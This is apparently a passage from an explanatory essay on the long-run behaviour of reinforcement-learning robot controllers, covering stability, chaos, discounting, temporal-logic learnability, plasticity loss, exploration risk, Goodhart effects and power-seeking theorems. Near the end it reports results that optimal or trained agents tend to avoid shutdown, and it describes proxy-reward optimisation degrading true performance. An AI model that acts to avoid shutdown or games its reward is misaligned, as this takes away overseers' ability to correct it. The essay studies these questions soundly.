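All the conditions hold. After $k$ strides, $V$ is $0.25^k$ times its initial value, so the robot approaches the middle from any starting point and never moves further away than where it started. The proof covers unlimited time and requires no trials because the rule for the next stride is known exactly.

### Noise, footsteps and missing observations

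Noise weakens this conclusion. If each stride adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, $V$ falls on average only while the robot is more than about 3.5 centimetres from the middle. The robot's position then has a stationary distribution with a standard deviation of about 3.5 centimetres, rather than settling at a point. If the errors follow a bell curve, the robot is more than 15 centimetres from the middle on about one stride in 67,000, or roughly once every nine hours at two strides per second. Given unlimited time, it will exceed any distance from the middle, including the distance to the wall.

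Contact with the floor causes a different difficulty. A robot's velocities jump when a foot lands, and four feet that can each be on or off the ground give 16 combinations at any instant. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, use a standard way around this, which is to look at the robot only once per cycle, for example whenever the front left foot lands. The Poincaré return map $P$ gives the state at the next landing from the state at this one, and a steady gait is a state that $P$ leaves unchanged. Small deviations $\xi$ from that state then follow

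$$\xi_{k+1} = A\,\xi_k$$

where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of $P$. The eigenvalues of $A$ are the factors by which deviations in particular directions grow or shrink per cycle, and the gait is stable if and only if all of them have a magnitude below one. The corridor example is a map of this kind with a single eigenvalue of 0.5. An eigenvalue of 0.9 would halve a deviation in about seven strides, and one of 1.05 would double it in about 14. Zhang and colleagues trained their policies by imitation, but the test applies to any controller.

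Partial observation can leave some deviations uncorrected. The Go1 policy does not observe its position in the building. If someone moves the robot 10 centimetres sideways, its observations stay the same and it continues along a parallel line, so the eigenvalue for this direction is exactly one. If a robot has memory, its state must also include that memory, because two robots in the same posture may act differently if the contents of their memory differ.

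### What researchers have found in learned controllers

Nobody can write down a Lyapunov function for a trained walking policy by inspecting its weights, so researchers estimate one from simulations. In *HALO*, Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026) do this for RL policies that control a hopper and a Unitree G1 humanoid. They record the state just before each landing, train a network to compress it into a few numbers, and learn a return map for those numbers. They then look for a Lyapunov function for the compressed system and map its region of attraction back to robot states. They report that this predicts the region's boundaries in the full simulation. Their theorem covers only states on a low-dimensional surface that contains the gait, and they assume that the robot returns to this surface quickly enough after a disturbance. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with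 Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024) instead starts from the region of attraction and builds a two-link walker's policy around it, which also shows when the walker can change gait.

Long and colleagues start from the agent's value function, add a correction learned by a second network, and relax the condition on $V$ so that it may rise for a while, as long as a weighted average of its values over the next several steps is lower than its present value. This suits a pendulum with a weak motor, which has to swing back and forth before it can reach the top. The relaxed condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum, and at all one million they sampled for two other trained policies that balanced a pole on a moving cart. Checking samples can still miss a violation between them, and the method has not yet been extended to humanoids.

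Other learned controllers don't settle at all. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how fast two nearly identical runs drift apart. If the gap between them is $\delta_t$ after $t$ steps, its long-run growth rate is the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty}\ \lim_{\delta_0 \to 0}\ \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{|\delta_t|}{|\delta_0|}$$

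The runs converge if the exponent is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. The loop is chaotic if the runs separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region. Young and Pugeault trained three algorithms on seven simulated tasks. In the simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, two of the algorithms produced negative exponents and the third, Dreamer V3, produced positive ones. All three produced positive exponents in every walking, standing and running task, although the policies earned high rewards. Changing a walker's initial tilt by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different run after 50 steps.

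*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) tracked both the positions and the memory states of maze agents trained with recurrent networks. The agents' Lyapunov exponents clustered around −0.004, which means that small disturbances slowly died out.

Young and Pugeault blame reward functions that leave much of the body unconstrained. The reward for humanoid walking in their tests covers only the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy has no reason to correct a deviation in an arm. Adding a penalty for divergence to Dreamer V3 lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks but made it negative in only one. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, try another remedy. They run a trained policy from 128 starting positions, pick the run with the highest reward, and train the policy further with a reward for staying close to that run in everything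 it observes. These are some of their results, with rewards out of 1,000:

| Task and algorithm | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, SAC | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 975.7 | 974.4 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 919.6 | 939.7 |
| Walker, PPO | 0.0455 | 0.0526 | 960.5 | 903.8 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.0117 | 0.0048 | 27.6 | 3.7 |

For SAC, a standard RL algorithm, the improvement is large. At the old rate, an error of 0.0001 in the humanoid's state would take about 48 steps to grow to 1, and at the new rate about 2,700. Young and Pugeault claim a tenfold improvement for PPO too, but their figures don't support this, and every exponent they report remains positive. The last row also shows that a policy with a low exponent can still fail at its task. The PPO humanoid never learned to walk, and its state is predictable because it lies on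 the floor.

Chaos limits how far ahead a robot's state can be predicted, but it doesn't necessarily make the robot fall. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives $1/\lambda$ as the approximate time beyond which predictions of the state become meaningless. Past that time, nobody could predict where the delivery robot's left front foot will be. Developers can still study how often the robot visits each state instead of following one run. They can't assume that it will stay upright, though, because in Young and Pugeault's tests some tiny disturbances led to much lower rewards and falls.

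### What discounting leaves out

Training puts little weight on what the robot does in the long run. The weights on future rewards, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon. For the Go1's discount factor of 0.99, this is 100 steps, or 2 seconds at 50 decisions per second. A fall 20 seconds (1,000 steps) away has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Even if the penalty for falling is 1,000 points, a robot that maximises its discounted return would accept that fall for an immediate reward of 0.05.

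Discounting does less harm to balance than one might expect, because the robot decides again at every step and a fall is discounted less as it gets closer. If the robot can still prevent the fall in the last two seconds, it has good reason to do so. Discounting mainly causes problems with consequences that the robot has to act on earlier. For example, by the time the battery is two seconds from empty, the robot can no longer reach the charger.

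An example that Long and colleagues take from earlier work shows that an optimal policy can even be unstable. An error doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it by $u$, so $x' = 2x + u$, and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$. The best policy multiplies the error by a constant factor, which depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Error after one step, relative to before |
|---|---|
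| 0.2 | 1.38 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 |

If the discount factor is below 1/3, the best policy lets the error grow forever. Correcting the error brings an immediate penalty, while most of the penalty for letting it grow comes later, when it is heavily discounted. Optimal policies can also be provably stable, and *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which the optimal value function is a Lyapunov function. But a trained policy is only approximately optimal, so this guarantee may not carry over to it.

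For an effective horizon of an eight-hour shift, developers would need a discount factor of about 0.9999993, and the chance events of a whole shift would then obscure the effect of any one action. They could instead drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step:

$$\rho(\pi) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$$

Average reward counts every moment equally, so getting stuck in the stairwell now matters. If deliveries are the only reward, a robot that eventually gets stuck there has an average of zero, but the average is the same whether this happens after nine days or nine years. A robot that spends its first month bumping into people and then works perfectly also scores as well as one that never bumps into anyone, because a finite period has no effect on the average over unlimited time. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning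 for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) also points out that RL algorithms offer no guarantees for average reward without further assumptions about the environment.

### Requirements without an end date

Temporal logic lets developers state long-run requirements directly. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines simple statements about the present state, such as "the robot is touching someone", with operators for time. The main operators are $\Box$ ("always"), $\Diamond$ ("eventually"), $\bigcirc$ ("at the next step") and $\mathcal{U}$ ("until"). Each run of the robot either satisfies a formula or violates it, and the goal is to find a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying it.

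Manganaris and colleagues also describe signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measures by how much a run meets or misses a requirement. The last formula in this table has such a limit, in seconds:

| Requirement | Formula | What a finite record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid people | $\Box\, \neg\text{contact}$ | Only that the robot has broken it |
| Eventually deliver | $\Diamond\, \text{delivered}$ | Only that the robot has met it |
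| Return to the charger again and again | $\Box\Diamond\, \text{charger}$ | Neither |
| Deliver within three minutes | $\Diamond_{[0,180]}\, \text{delivered}$ | Either |

The order of the operators matters. $\Box\Diamond\,\text{charger}$ means that the robot is at the charger infinitely often, while $\Diamond\Box\,\text{charger}$ means that it eventually stays there forever.

A formula can also be too strict to be useful. If people stumble into the robot with some fixed probability per hour, however small, contact is eventually certain under any policy. Every policy then satisfies $\Box\,\neg\text{contact}$ with probability zero, so the formula does not distinguish a robot that bumps into someone every hour from one that does so once a century.

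### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

Yang and colleagues study when an agent can learn to satisfy an LTL formula in an unknown environment with a standard kind of guarantee. The developers choose an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and a permitted risk $\delta$. After $N$ samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This must hold in every environment, and $N$ may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. Of the four formulas in the table, only the one with the time limit meets this condition.

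Rare events are the reason. Suppose a policy fails with a probability of one in a million at each step. In 10,000 steps, the chance of seeing a failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

so 99% of such tests show nothing wrong. Yet the chance of surviving $n$ steps, $(1-10^{-6})^n$, shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, which makes eventual failure certain. At 50 steps per second, the test lasts 200 seconds and the failure comes after five and a half hours on average. More data moves the problem to rarer events. A run of 400 million steps would almost certainly reveal this failure, but would reveal one with a chance of one in ten billion per step only about 4% of the time. A robot that ran continuously would suffer that failure after about six years on average.

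This doesn't yet prove that learning is impossible, because if every policy had the same chance of failure, the agent could not choose wrongly. Yang and colleagues therefore construct two environments in which the right choice depends on an event the agent may never have seen.

In an office version, the robot stands before two identical turnstiles that almost always stay shut. In building 1, the left one opens with probability $p$ per attempt and leads to the recipient, while the right one opens equally rarely and leads to a courtyard with no way out. Building 2 is the other way round. The formula is "eventually deliver". A robot that keeps trying the correct turnstile delivers with certainty, however small $p$ is. The proof then has three steps:

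1. Whatever the robot does, it eventually gets through one of the turnstiles. The one that leads to the recipient in building 1 leads to the courtyard in building 2, so a policy's chances of success in the two buildings add up to one. If $\varepsilon$ is below a half, no policy is accurate enough in both.
2. With a probability of at least $(1-p)^N$, no turnstile opens during $N$ samples. The data then look the same in both buildings, and in at least one building the agent ends up with an inadequate policy at least half the time.
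3. The risk in that building is therefore at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N$. Keeping it below $\delta$ requires

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For a permitted risk of 10%, this means about 1,600 samples if $p$ is 0.001 and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Because $p$ is unknown to the agent, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough. The bound holds even if developers can place the robot in any state and try any action there.

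The same pair of buildings works for other formulas if the labels are changed. For "always avoid people", contact occurs only in the courtyard. For "return to the charger again and again", the only charger is on the recipient's side. Yang and colleagues prove that a similar change works for every formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

They also ran several published algorithms for LTL objectives. In one experiment with the two-action environment, they varied $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. In the results they show in detail, this share rose from zero to one as samples increased, whatever the value of $p$, but reaching 90% took far more samples when $p$ was small. The algorithms therefore learn in each of these environments, but developers who don't know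 $p$ cannot tell when they have enough samples. The theorem is likewise a worst-case result, so it does not imply that a particular robot will fail in a particular building.

### Ways round the theorem

The developers can put a time limit on every requirement, for example no contact during an eight-hour shift. Yang and colleagues also prove that such time-limited formulas are learnable in finite environments. But a shift has 1.44 million steps, so keeping the risk of contact below 1% per shift means keeping it below about seven in a billion per step. The guarantee also ends with the shift, and a robot with a 1% risk per shift has a 92% chance of at least one contact in 250 shifts. For deliveries, a three-minute limit means that a parcel arriving one second late counts as a failure, the same as one that never arrives.

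In discounted versions of the logic, formulas look the same but mean something different. Geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, gives each temporal operator a random time limit. If the limit has a one in 10,000 chance of expiring at each step, "always avoid people" means avoiding them for about 10,000 steps on average. A policy with a one in a million chance of touching someone at each step then satisfies the formula about 99% of the time, although under the original logic it is certain to violate the formula eventually.

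Other methods relax the formula by an adjustable amount and recover the original as that amount approaches zero. Yang and colleagues conjecture that formulas with a fixed relaxation are learnable, as discounted rewards are. For some of these methods, a small enough relaxation yields the best policy for the original formula, but how small depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

A third approach assumes that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.001, about 4,600 attempts at an action will reveal any particular possible outcome with 99% confidence. In a simulator, developers can sometimes know the minimum because they set the probabilities themselves, such as the chance that a door is locked. In a real building they would have to estimate it, and the guarantee would depend on an assumption that trials cannot confirm, because no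 finite set of observations can rule out a rarer event.

An algorithm can also report the accuracy of the policy it finds instead of promising an accuracy in advance. Yang and colleagues mention one that returns a policy together with a value of $\varepsilon$, but that value may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

All these methods learn from samples. The corridor proof needed no samples to establish its conclusion about unlimited time, because it started from an exact rule for how the robot's position changes. For a real robot, developers would have to replace that rule with a model of the robot's body, its network and the people around it, and the conclusion would hold only as long as that model was accurate.

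## What happens as learning and optimisation continue

The developers could let the delivery robot's network keep learning in the building instead of freezing it. The robot's limit behaviour in learning time is what it does as it gathers experience without end. This differs from its limit behaviour in optimisation, which is the policy that training approaches as it pushes the return towards its maximum, with the reward function and environment held fixed. A robot can learn for decades without coming near that maximum, and developers with a fast simulator may get close to it before the robot has moved in the real world.

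### When learning converges

The best-known convergence proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the number for the action just taken towards the reward plus the best value available next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1. The proof needs bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, which developers can easily arrange, and four conditions that a robot with a neural network has trouble meeting:

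| Condition | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions, each pair with its own table entry | Joint angles are continuous, and the same weights serve every situation |
| Fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state and action | Sensors show only part of the state, and the building changes |
| The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | Most situations never recur exactly, and some actions end the trial for good |
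| The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares do not | Developers usually keep the rate fixed or adjust it to suit the run |

A learning rate of $1/n$ at the $n$th visit meets the last condition. The rates add up to infinity, so the agent can correct any initial error, and they shrink fast enough for chance variation to average out. But this schedule suits only a building that stays the same. If a door closes for good after 1,000 visits, the next visit corrects only about 0.1% of the error. With a fixed rate, the estimates would adjust faster but never settle.

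### The deadly triad

Learning can also diverge, meaning that the estimates grow without bound. In their RL textbook, Sutton and Barto use the term "deadly triad" for three elements that may cause divergence when combined: function approximation (different estimates share weights), bootstrapping (the agent corrects one estimate towards another) and off-policy learning (the agent trains on steps in different proportions from those its current policy would produce).

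Suppose a critic has a single weight $w$ and values the corridor at $w$ and the lobby at $2w$. Neither place ever brings any reward, so the correct weight is 0, but $w$ starts at 1. The agent keeps replaying one stored step, from the corridor to the lobby:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(\gamma \cdot 2w - w)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098. The agent raises the corridor's value towards the lobby's, but this raises the lobby's value by twice as much. After 100 updates, $w$ exceeds 11,000.

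Removing any one of the ingredients stops the growth in this example. If the agent stores values in a table, the lobby's value doesn't change, and the corridor's approaches it. If the agent uses the measured return, which is 0, as its target, each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9. If it instead trains on both this step and the next, where the trip ends in the lobby with no reward, the second update multiplies $w$ by 0.6, which more than offsets the growth from the first.

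PPO largely avoids off-policy learning because it discards old data. Algorithms such as SAC reuse old data, which matters on a real robot because new data is hard to collect. They therefore combine off-policy learning with bootstrapping and function approximation. To steady the critic's targets, they compute them with a slowly changing copy of the critic, which usually works but doesn't guarantee convergence.

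### Losing the ability to learn

A network whose estimates stay bounded may still become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in 2024. They trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. They found the same decline in RL, with a simulated four-legged robot walking on a floor whose friction kept changing. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of little-used units to random values. Loss of plasticity can build up over many tasks, unlike primacy bias, in which early data do lasting damage.

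*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) groups this work with research on transfer and changing environments under the name continual RL. Researchers still propose several causes for the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites units that fall silent and the curvature of the training loss, meaning how its slope changes with the weights. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) recommends measuring the gradients that reach a unit rather than its output. Proposed remedies include new activation functions and ways of resetting weights.

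An office robot's ability to keep learning depends a lot on how suddenly its world changes. Dohare and colleagues switched tasks abruptly, whereas floors wear down over months. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) studies gradual change. The developers could test for loss of plasticity by training a copy of the working network and a fresh network on the same new task, and comparing how quickly they learn it.

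### Optimal in the end

Even an ideal learner can promise only so much. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider agents that know nothing about their surroundings except that a computer program could simulate them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are rescaled to the same range. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the best possible value in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$ that the agent has actually lived through, and $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ the value of its own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

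$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\big] = 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap vanishes on average:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\big] = 0$$

A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter prove three impossibility results for the class of all deterministic computable environments:

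- No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if a program can compute the discount function.
- No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. An environment can run a copy of the policy's program, predict its next action, and reward only the other one.
- With some discount functions, under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages, no policy of any kind is weakly asymptotically optimal.

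An office robot can illustrate the proof of the first result. The robot earns 0.5 per step by working and nothing by waiting at a locked door. A strongly optimal robot must eventually stop waiting there for long stretches. A second building is identical up to that point, but from then on the door opens after 28 steps of uninterrupted waiting and gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting is worth about 0.75 there, compared with 0.5 for working. The robot never waits long enough to find out, so it is not optimal in the second building.

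This argument covers deterministic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that randomises its experiments and is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded. Inq never stops experimenting, but its probability of exploring shrinks towards zero, and so does the expected loss from exploring. No program can compute Inq for the full class. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter also construct a weakly optimal agent, which explores in ever longer and rarer bursts and is not computable either. They point out that an environment built to defeat a particular program is about as complicated as the program, and that the real world is not generally so adversarial.

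### Why such an agent tries everything

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. Suppose the building has a staircase that the robot can fall down but not climb back up, and there is nothing to deliver at the bottom. Once the robot is there, its own value and the best possible value are both 0, so it counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable when some states have no way out.

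Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that the definition also drives the robot towards the stairs. For a strongly optimal agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with random events.
2. No course of action in the real building brings near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.
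3. Take any behaviour that a program could carry out, such as stepping onto the top stair, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such as standing at the top of the staircase. Suppose the agent tries the behaviour there seven times and never again. Some computable environment matches the real one so far but gives maximal reward forever after the eighth attempt. In that environment the agent would keep falling short of the optimum, which contradicts the first premise. It must therefore try the behaviour infinitely often.
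4. Suppose each attempt causes some event, such as a fall, with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The chance that $n$ attempts pass without the event is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero.

With a 1% risk per attempt, the chance of a fall within 500 attempts is over 99%. The same reasoning applies to every event, so with probability 1 each event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer has recurring opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The same is true for a weakly optimal agent, except that the event may remain accessible for a share of the time that shrinks towards zero.

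If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated, meaning unable to bring its destruction about. Incapacitation can be harmless for a delivery robot. For example, a caretaker can lock the stairwell so that the robot can't fall down it. But the caretaker would need to do the same for every other serious accident, including those nobody has thought of.

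The No Heaven assumption is weaker than it sounds, because it allows the robot to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, just not for nearly all of its effective horizon. For example, a robot that earns 1 on delivery and 0 on the way satisfies it. If people did guarantee maximal reward forever, an agent that recognised this could stop exploring, in effect freezing its policy. The asymptotically optimal agents known when Cohen and colleagues wrote would keep trying everything even with that guarantee.

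The theorem shows that if a robot can break things beyond repair, developers shouldn't want a guarantee that it is optimal in every computable environment. This doesn't predict that a robot trained with PPO will throw itself down the stairs, because PPO is nowhere near optimal in that sense.

### Mentors, pessimism, resets and modest goals

One response is to let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects to gain more information. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over approaches zero, and Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested an approximation of Mentee in a 10×10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random.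 Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control on about 7% of steps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor's, but it can still walk into a trap when it acts on a mistaken belief.

Mentors also have to give the agent their attention. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn without the risk of catastrophe, both the rate at which the agent asks for help and the amount by which it underperforms the mentor can approach zero.

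The usual standard for learning is too lenient when mistakes can be disasters. An agent that makes $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes in $T$ steps makes 100 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, which would normally count as successful learning, but the number of disasters grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total shortfall over a whole run to approach zero as runs get longer.

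A pessimistic robot considers several models of the building that fit its experience and picks the plan with the best worst case. If one model has a useful shortcut at the bottom of the stairs and another has no way back, the robot stays in the corridor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) links pessimism to conservative behaviour. The robot may therefore never discover a real shortcut, and if its models include a possible disaster behind every door, it may not move at all. A mentor would let a pessimistic robot learn about the shortcut without taking the risk itself.

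Resets remove some traps. In the simulator, each episode starts afresh, so a fall affects only the current one. In the building, a person can carry the robot back upstairs, so falling down the stairs is only a serious setback. But a reset can't undo an injury to someone standing below. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, where parents try to arrange a world in which mistakes are recoverable, so a broken arm is acceptable but a broken neck is not.

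The developers can also give up on optimality. A Bayesian agent, which weighs each hypothesis by its probability, may decide that more exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a safe action with a reward of 0.5 per step and an alternative that gives nothing until some unknown time, after which it gives 1, or else never gives any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 50% prior chance that the alternative never gives a reward, trying it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.456, so the agent stops trying. It may miss the higher reward, but that seems a good tradeoff for a robot that could fall down a staircase while exploring.

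### Pushing harder on an imperfect reward

Almost any proxy reward ranks some pairs of policies wrongly, so even on a fixed task, training can move from the better policy of such a pair to the worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RL, the true return first rises along with the proxy and then falls as optimisation continues.

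*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically, using the same visit counts as the theorem on reward hacking. In a finite environment, the possible counts form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Training on the proxy moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy return, until the policy reaches a side. The policy then moves along the side in whatever direction still raises the proxy return, and this may lower the true return.

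Suppose the delivery robot divides its time between urgent parcels, ordinary parcels and standing idle. The developers value time spent on urgent parcels at 2 and on ordinary ones at 1, but the proxy has these weights the wrong way round. Training starts from equal shares:

| Stage of training | Urgent | Ordinary | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
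| Reaches the side of the polytope | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first the robot replaces idling with ordinary deliveries, which raises both returns. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy return only by neglecting urgent parcels.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. The developers need an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. They stop before the first update for which

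$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return $J_1$ per unit of distance travelled in the polytope, where $\eta_i$ is the list of visit counts of policy $\pi_i$. On the right-hand side, $M R_1$ is the proxy reward without the part that no policy can influence. In the example, the angle is 60 degrees and the threshold is 1.22. The gain per unit is 1.41 on the way to the side of the polytope but drops below the threshold, to 0.71, along it. The rule therefore stops training at that side, where the true return peaks.

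The rule stops before the return could drop under any true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy, so it can stop too early. If the proxy had been right, stopping at the side would have lost a sixth of the achievable return. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. The true return dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 cases without the rule. It never dropped when the rule was used, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

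The rewards were generated at random, so 19.3% is not an estimate for rewards that engineers write. The guarantee also fails if the angle is larger than the developers believe. They could estimate the angle by having people judge a sample of behaviour, but measuring visit counts for a walking robot takes a lot of work and gives noisy results. For such a robot, it is more practical to check the true outcome regularly during training and keep the policy from before that outcome got worse.

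### Keeping options open

A well-chosen reward may still have side effects at the optimum. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what optimal policies have in common across reward functions. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of possible rewards:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

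The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction rescales the total to an average per step.

Suppose the robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, someone will switch it off for good. If it goes right, it reaches three rooms and can move between them or stay in any of them. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being switched off is 1/2, because the robot has no choices left. The power of each room is 3/4, the expected maximum of three such numbers.

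A robot that maximises average reward will end up in the best of the four places. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the places in 24 ways. Being switched off is best in six of these, and one of the three rooms is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues generalise this argument. If the outcomes available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Since a shut-down agent usually has no further options, most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

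The theorem about final outcomes assumes a finite environment, an optimal policy and an agent that maximises average reward. A related result covers any discount factor but requires a closer symmetry between the options. "Most" refers to the number of rearrangements, not the probability that developers will choose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to write good rewards. The delivery robot's developers could easily give it a high reward for staying off when somebody presses the switch.

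Turner and colleagues assume optimal policies, but concede that trained policies aren't optimal. Later work weakens this assumption. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with retargetability, which means that changing the agent's parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training leaves the agent with some goal that fits the rewards it received. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

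*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that neither these theorems nor the informal arguments establish a claim strong enough to support fears of existential catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that they will, but argues that it will probably predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of near-absolute power. A parcel robot has no such chance. If its policy resembles the Go1's, the policy also looks only about two seconds ahead and probably has no representation of being switched off. The theorems become more relevant if developers add a planner that evaluates plans over whole shifts and models what the off switch does.

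### Agents that do not maximise

SatisfIA, a research project on the design of AI agents, proposes to avoid maximisation altogether. Its agents receive an aspiration, such as "collect 3.5 apples on average", and try to match that average exactly. A rule of "at least 3.5" would still allow the agent to collect as many as it could.

In the project's example, an agent can walk to the market, take public transport, which arrives in time with a probability of 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys three apples or six. The agent first works out the lowest and highest average that each choice allows: 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport and 0 for staying at home. An aspiration of 3.5 is feasible for both ways of travelling. Suppose it chooses public transport:

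1. The aspiration of 3.5 lies three quarters of the way from 2 to 4.
2. If the agent reaches the market, it takes the point three quarters of the way from 3 to 6, which is 5.25, as its new aspiration. If it arrives too late, the only feasible value is 0.
3. At the market, it buys six apples with a probability of 75% and three otherwise, which averages 5.25.

The average over both outcomes of the journey is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 5.25 = 3.5$. SatisfIA proves that this method always meets a feasible aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct, finite and free of loops.

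Usually only a few policies maximise a quantity, but many give it a particular average value. Designers can use this freedom to prefer policies that change little in the environment or avoid extreme actions. Without such a preference, an agent can achieve the right average and still do harm. SatisfIA warns that an agent asked to restore the earth's average temperature could randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

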